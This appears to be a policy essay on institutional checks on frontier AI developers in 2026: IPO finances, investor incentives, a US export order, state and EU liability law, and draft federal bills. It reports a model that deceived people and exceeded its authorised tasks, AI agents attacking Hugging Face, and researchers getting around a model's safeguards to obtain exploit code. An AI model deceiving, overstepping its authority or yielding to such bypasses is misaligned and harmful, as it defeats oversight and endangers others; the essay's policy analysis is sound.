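The warnings didn't discourage buyers. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day of trading, 19 November, although American share indexes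 were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

### Bills that continue during a pause

By early November Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a slightly higher total from a later version of the filing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

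At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than its commitments for the first year. Those commitments then average at least $117 billion a year through 2030. The company needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, and it expects more capable models to provide that growth. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

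Anthropic could pause briefly despite these commitments. The $131 billion it held before the listing was almost twice the first year's commitments. The company can also switch computers reserved for training to serving customers or doing safety research, and $213.8 billion of the $895 billion is conditional or can be cancelled (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026).

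A pause of a year or two would be much harder. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion while its annual computing bill rose to $117 billion, it would be short by $49 billion a year before paying any staff. It could borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate, but the investors and suppliers it approached would gain influence over when the pause ended. Commitments a developer made when business was good can therefore give outsiders power over it, even if its share structure gives them none, and they would probably use that power to restart development.

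### Two models held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

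These faults would have made Astra a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was also under legal pressure over the attack on Hugging Face, and Florida asked a court to restrict its new models on the day the news came out. OpenAI probably lost little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its shares were not publicly traded, so there was no market price to indicate what investors thought.

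Anthropic's delay in training its next model, announced on 30 November, is a better test because no faulty product forced the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, and it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

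The delay has costs for Anthropic. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model to improve safety*, 2026). It also postponed some product launches (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, 2026). If the next model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost nearly $800 million at the third-quarter rate of revenue.

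Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened that day. At the closing price on their first day of trading, a rise of that size would be worth about $120 billion. Investors probably weren't responding only to Anthropic's caution. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. That ability may have attracted investors. They may also have liked Amodei's call for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. The safest conclusion is that investors didn't punish a six-week delay, which is little evidence of how they would react to a year-long one.

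Shareholders can't have forced the decision, because the founders control most votes. Employees probably had more influence. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Other safety researchers left too. Amodei also says competition for staff can spread good practice. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety policy to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then take more interest in the policy.

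Sceptics can point out that the training delay came eleven days after Anthropic sold its shares. David Karpf, a critic of technology companies, complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay the listing. Mowshowitz had understood the October filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did, so even a six-week delay went further than he expected. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he judges that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

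### Do shareholders want caution?

A catastrophe could wipe out a developer's shares, so its owners have some reason to want safety. But limited liability means they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage others suffer. They also gain if their company gets ahead. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, named commercial pressure as one reason developers keep going despite believing AI could cause human extinction, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

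The answer depends on what else the shareholder owns. Suppose that releasing a model early would raise a developer's value by 2 percent but add a 1 percent chance of a disaster that bankrupts it and cuts the value of all other companies by 10 percent. One investor has $30 billion in the developer and nothing else. A large fund has the same stake and another $970 billion spread across other companies.

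| | Investor with one company | Fund with the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $600 million | $600 million |
| Expected loss on the developer | $300 million | $300 million |
| Expected loss on other companies | None | $970 million |
| Overall result | Gains $300 million | Loses $670 million |

An investor who owns shares in only one AI developer may want it to release a model early, while a diversified fund may not. The fund can absorb the failure of one company, but it can't avoid losses from damage to the whole economy. If it owns shares in several developers, it also gains little when one takes customers from another.

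This makes large funds the shareholders most likely to favour caution, at least against disasters that markets would survive. The funds would still have to believe the danger was real and large enough. If the disaster in the example cut other companies' value by only 2 percent, the fund's expected loss on those companies would fall to $194 million, and it would favour the early release too.

Such funds have little power over the leading developers. The founders of Alphabet and Meta, like Anthropic's, hold most of the votes in their companies. An index fund can't easily refuse to invest either, because it has to buy whatever its index contains. Investors who finance a developer before it goes public have the best chance to set conditions, since it needs their money and can still change its rules. But they are more likely to have much of their wealth in that one company, and so to resemble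 the investor who gains from speed.

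## What governments add, and what they can take away

Each of the checks on AI developers gets much of its power from law. A family can sue OpenAI because state law makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, and shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus because Congress gave them that right in 1933. Legislators could strengthen the checks by making insurance compulsory for the largest developers or giving evaluators a legal right to see internal models. They can also weaken them. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, and the main safety suits against OpenAI were brought under state law.

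A government can also bypass the other institutions and give a developer a direct order, which is much faster.

| Kind of action | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order | US export controls on two Anthropic models | 3 days from release to withdrawal |
| New law | California's law on frontier AI | About a year from the veto of an earlier bill |
| Lawsuit | The Setzer case against Character.AI | 15 months from the death to the first major ruling |
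| Technical standards | The EU's AI standards | More than the two years allowed |
| Insurance | The American cyber insurance market | Roughly 20 years to mature, by CSIS's estimate |

The comparison is rough because the starting points differ, but no other check on a frontier developer has been nearly as fast as the export order.

### Eighteen days without two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

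The government learned of Amazon's report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Export controls normally restrict the sale abroad of goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

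Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

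Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner.

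No court ruled on these objections. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case after the models became available again.

### What the order rested on

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also said the threat was overstated. Anthropic says that the government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the company's original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

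Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said this kind of letter didn't need the review by other departments that a licence application would get (S&P Global, 2026). The government may have had secret evidence, but it never published a test that Fable had failed.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick what standard the department had applied, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade it to lift the order. A developer trying to avoid a similar order would need the same answers.

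Anthropic regained access by negotiating. It trained a new filter that blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. The department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, points out that Anthropic has no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal if that happens.

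The episode shows how much a government can do that the other checks can't. The government didn't have to wait for an injury or find a plaintiff, and Anthropic's wealth made no difference. The order even applied within the company, cutting off foreign staff. But American employees could have kept using the models internally, and the order didn't stop Anthropic from training a successor.

The same freedom from rules makes such orders dangerous. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models and had declared the company a risk to the defence supply chain. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the order may have been legitimate, but argues that a president with this power could hold back one company's model and let a favoured rival release its own. Amazon also had conflicting interests,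 since it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but sells competing models, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. Developers may become less willing to let outsiders test their models if one disputed finding can take a product off the market.

### A secret standard

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The executive order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Two weeks after Anthropic withdrew its models, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first, and waited until July for approval to release it widely. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

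The administration finished the detailed framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

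Secrecy also makes the framework useless to other institutions. An insurer can't make cover depend on a test it has never seen, and a jury can't treat failing that test as evidence of carelessness. If the government published its criteria, insurers and juries could use them without further action by officials.

### What the states require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law might not protect an employee who took a concern straight to one.

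The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, even if the violation contributes to an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic took in $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The limit applies only to these fines, so victims can still sue for their full losses.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that emphasized liability more. Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to focus on disclosure instead, because incident reports would help insurers and governments learn which precautions work. The reports and published safety frameworks probably matter more than the fines. They give an attorney general a written promise to compare with what the developer did, and a lawsuit over a broken promise can cost far more than $1 million.

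New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. Illinois has added a requirement for independent audits, so audits there don't depend on a developer's goodwill.

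The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. An earlier executive order required the Commerce Department to name "onerous" ones by March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. However, canceling a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so a president can't do it simply by objecting.

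### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to treat software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply the revised directive from 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. Under it, someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that anybody was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data.

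The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A judge can order a company to hand over evidence and, if it refuses, presume that its product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Suppose a French teenager died after conversations with a chatbot released in 2027. The parents could ask a judge to order the developer to hand over its test records, and if the developer refused, the court could presume that the chatbot was defective.

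Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't help a company whose servers an AI agent had attacked. It doesn't cover purely financial losses either, and it probably wouldn't apply to a model that a developer used only inside its American offices.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people and companies bring negligence claims over AI. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's breach of duty had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a company attacked by an AI agent must still rely on national law, which differs among the 27 member states.

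### The American proposals

By early December 2026, three main proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress or in draft, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the news site Transformer. Anthropic had also published a framework in June and circulated a draft bill that leaked in October. None of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | Liability and fines | Evaluators | Power to block a release | Effect on state law |
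|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Fines of up to $1 million a day per violation in the June draft | Private evaluators that must meet licensing standards, in the July version | Yes, in the latest version | Leaves stronger state laws in place, in the latest version |
| MONITOR Act | No major change reported | Overseen by a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
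| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Government staff inside the companies | Yes, and it could limit how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| Anthropic's June framework | State liability remains, and fines rise with revenue | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed and randomly assigned | Several options, through an agency or a court | Overrides state law only if federal rules are at least as strong |
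| Anthropic's October draft | State child-safety and civil rights laws remain | Registered evaluators that certify themselves and can take developers' money | Only through a federal court, for imminent catastrophes | Overrides some state AI laws and limits state courts |

The FRONTIER Act became stronger over the year. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the first draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relied on private audits twice a year and gave no agency a veto over releases. The version introduced in July would have overridden state laws such as SB 53. Trahan's revision would keep the stronger state laws and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

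Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the simplest rule, but it applies only at release, after training and any earlier internal use. The SAFE AI Act would reach earlier decisions by putting government evaluators inside the companies. Its liability rule would also suit a case like the Hugging Face attack, in which a developer says it never intended what its agents did. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and developers might produce several generations of models in that time.

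Overriding state law creates a timing problem. OpenAI proposed in June that Congress copy the main state requirements into federal law and then preempt the states. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block it, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the necessary tests and qualified assessors don't exist yet. If Congress cancelled state laws at once and the federal system took two years to build, developers would be subject to neither during that time.

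### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* two days before it received the export order. The framework would require developers to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would also have to publish risk reports every six months, covering internal models as well if these were substantially riskier than the released ones. Anthropic warned that developers might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, with a common fund to pay them, much as in the Gujarat experiment.

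Under the framework, an agency could fine the developer of a dangerous model, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first, perhaps giving it temporary powers for emergencies.

The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October was narrower. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

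The figures match those in California's law, but there they help define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, while in Anthropic's draft they limit when the government can act. The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle than the numbers. If evaluators thought a model had a 2 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people within three years, the expected toll would be 2,000 deaths, but a judge might reasonably decide that the danger wasn't imminent.

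The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't mention the harm that leaving the model available might cause.

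Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators could still fear losing the next contract. They also wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

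The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. This could defeat many of the injunction requests that states and nonprofits made in autumn 2026. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim credits Anthropic with good provisions on security and on models that escape containment, but concludes that its business interests won.

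After the order in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to examine the government's evidence. A court can do that without delaying the government's action. The proposal in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would let senior officials halt training, internal use or release immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to request an extension by Monday evening, and then show substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If the government's evidence was as weak as Anthropic believed, Fable might have returned within days.

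In response to the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

### Do private checks crowd out regulation?

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that governments may put off regulating if they expect private institutions to do the work. American officials long hoped that cyber insurers would collect data on attacks, and Congress didn't require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff believe such reporting could have started twenty years earlier.

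It is hard to know whether officials would have acted sooner without insurers to rely on. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed the reporting law, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Insurers didn't cause that delay, and business opposition might have held up an earlier law anyway.

The history of steam boilers partly supports the crowding-out argument. Insurers had been inspecting boilers for four decades before Massachusetts adopted legal rules, and their inspections may have made the problem seem less urgent. But the inspections also gave engineers long experience with failing boilers, which they could use when writing the national code.

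Supporters of private checks can reply that regulators lack evidence and staff. The export order began with a discovery by Amazon's researchers, and Hugging Face told OpenAI about the July attack before any regulator knew of it. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every 13 hours in the third quarter. ARI expects the government could keep enough experts to judge difficult cases but not enough to examine every developer continuously, so ARI would eventually let private evaluators help. The government would always do some of the work itself so that it could check the evaluators' work, and it alone would decide whether a developer's precautions were adequate.

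Private checks are also useful when a regulator isn't independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the government's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to the White House. If an administration ignored a danger to protect a favoured company, a state attorney general or an injured person could still sue, and an outside evaluator could still publish its findings.

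The risk of crowding out is greatest when legislators offer to remove one check in exchange for another. Dean Ball's certification scheme would do this by protecting certified developers from some lawsuits. Anthropic's June framework would have required independent evaluation while leaving state liability intact. But its October draft would have removed state courts' power to suspend a model and relied on evaluators whom developers could choose and pay.
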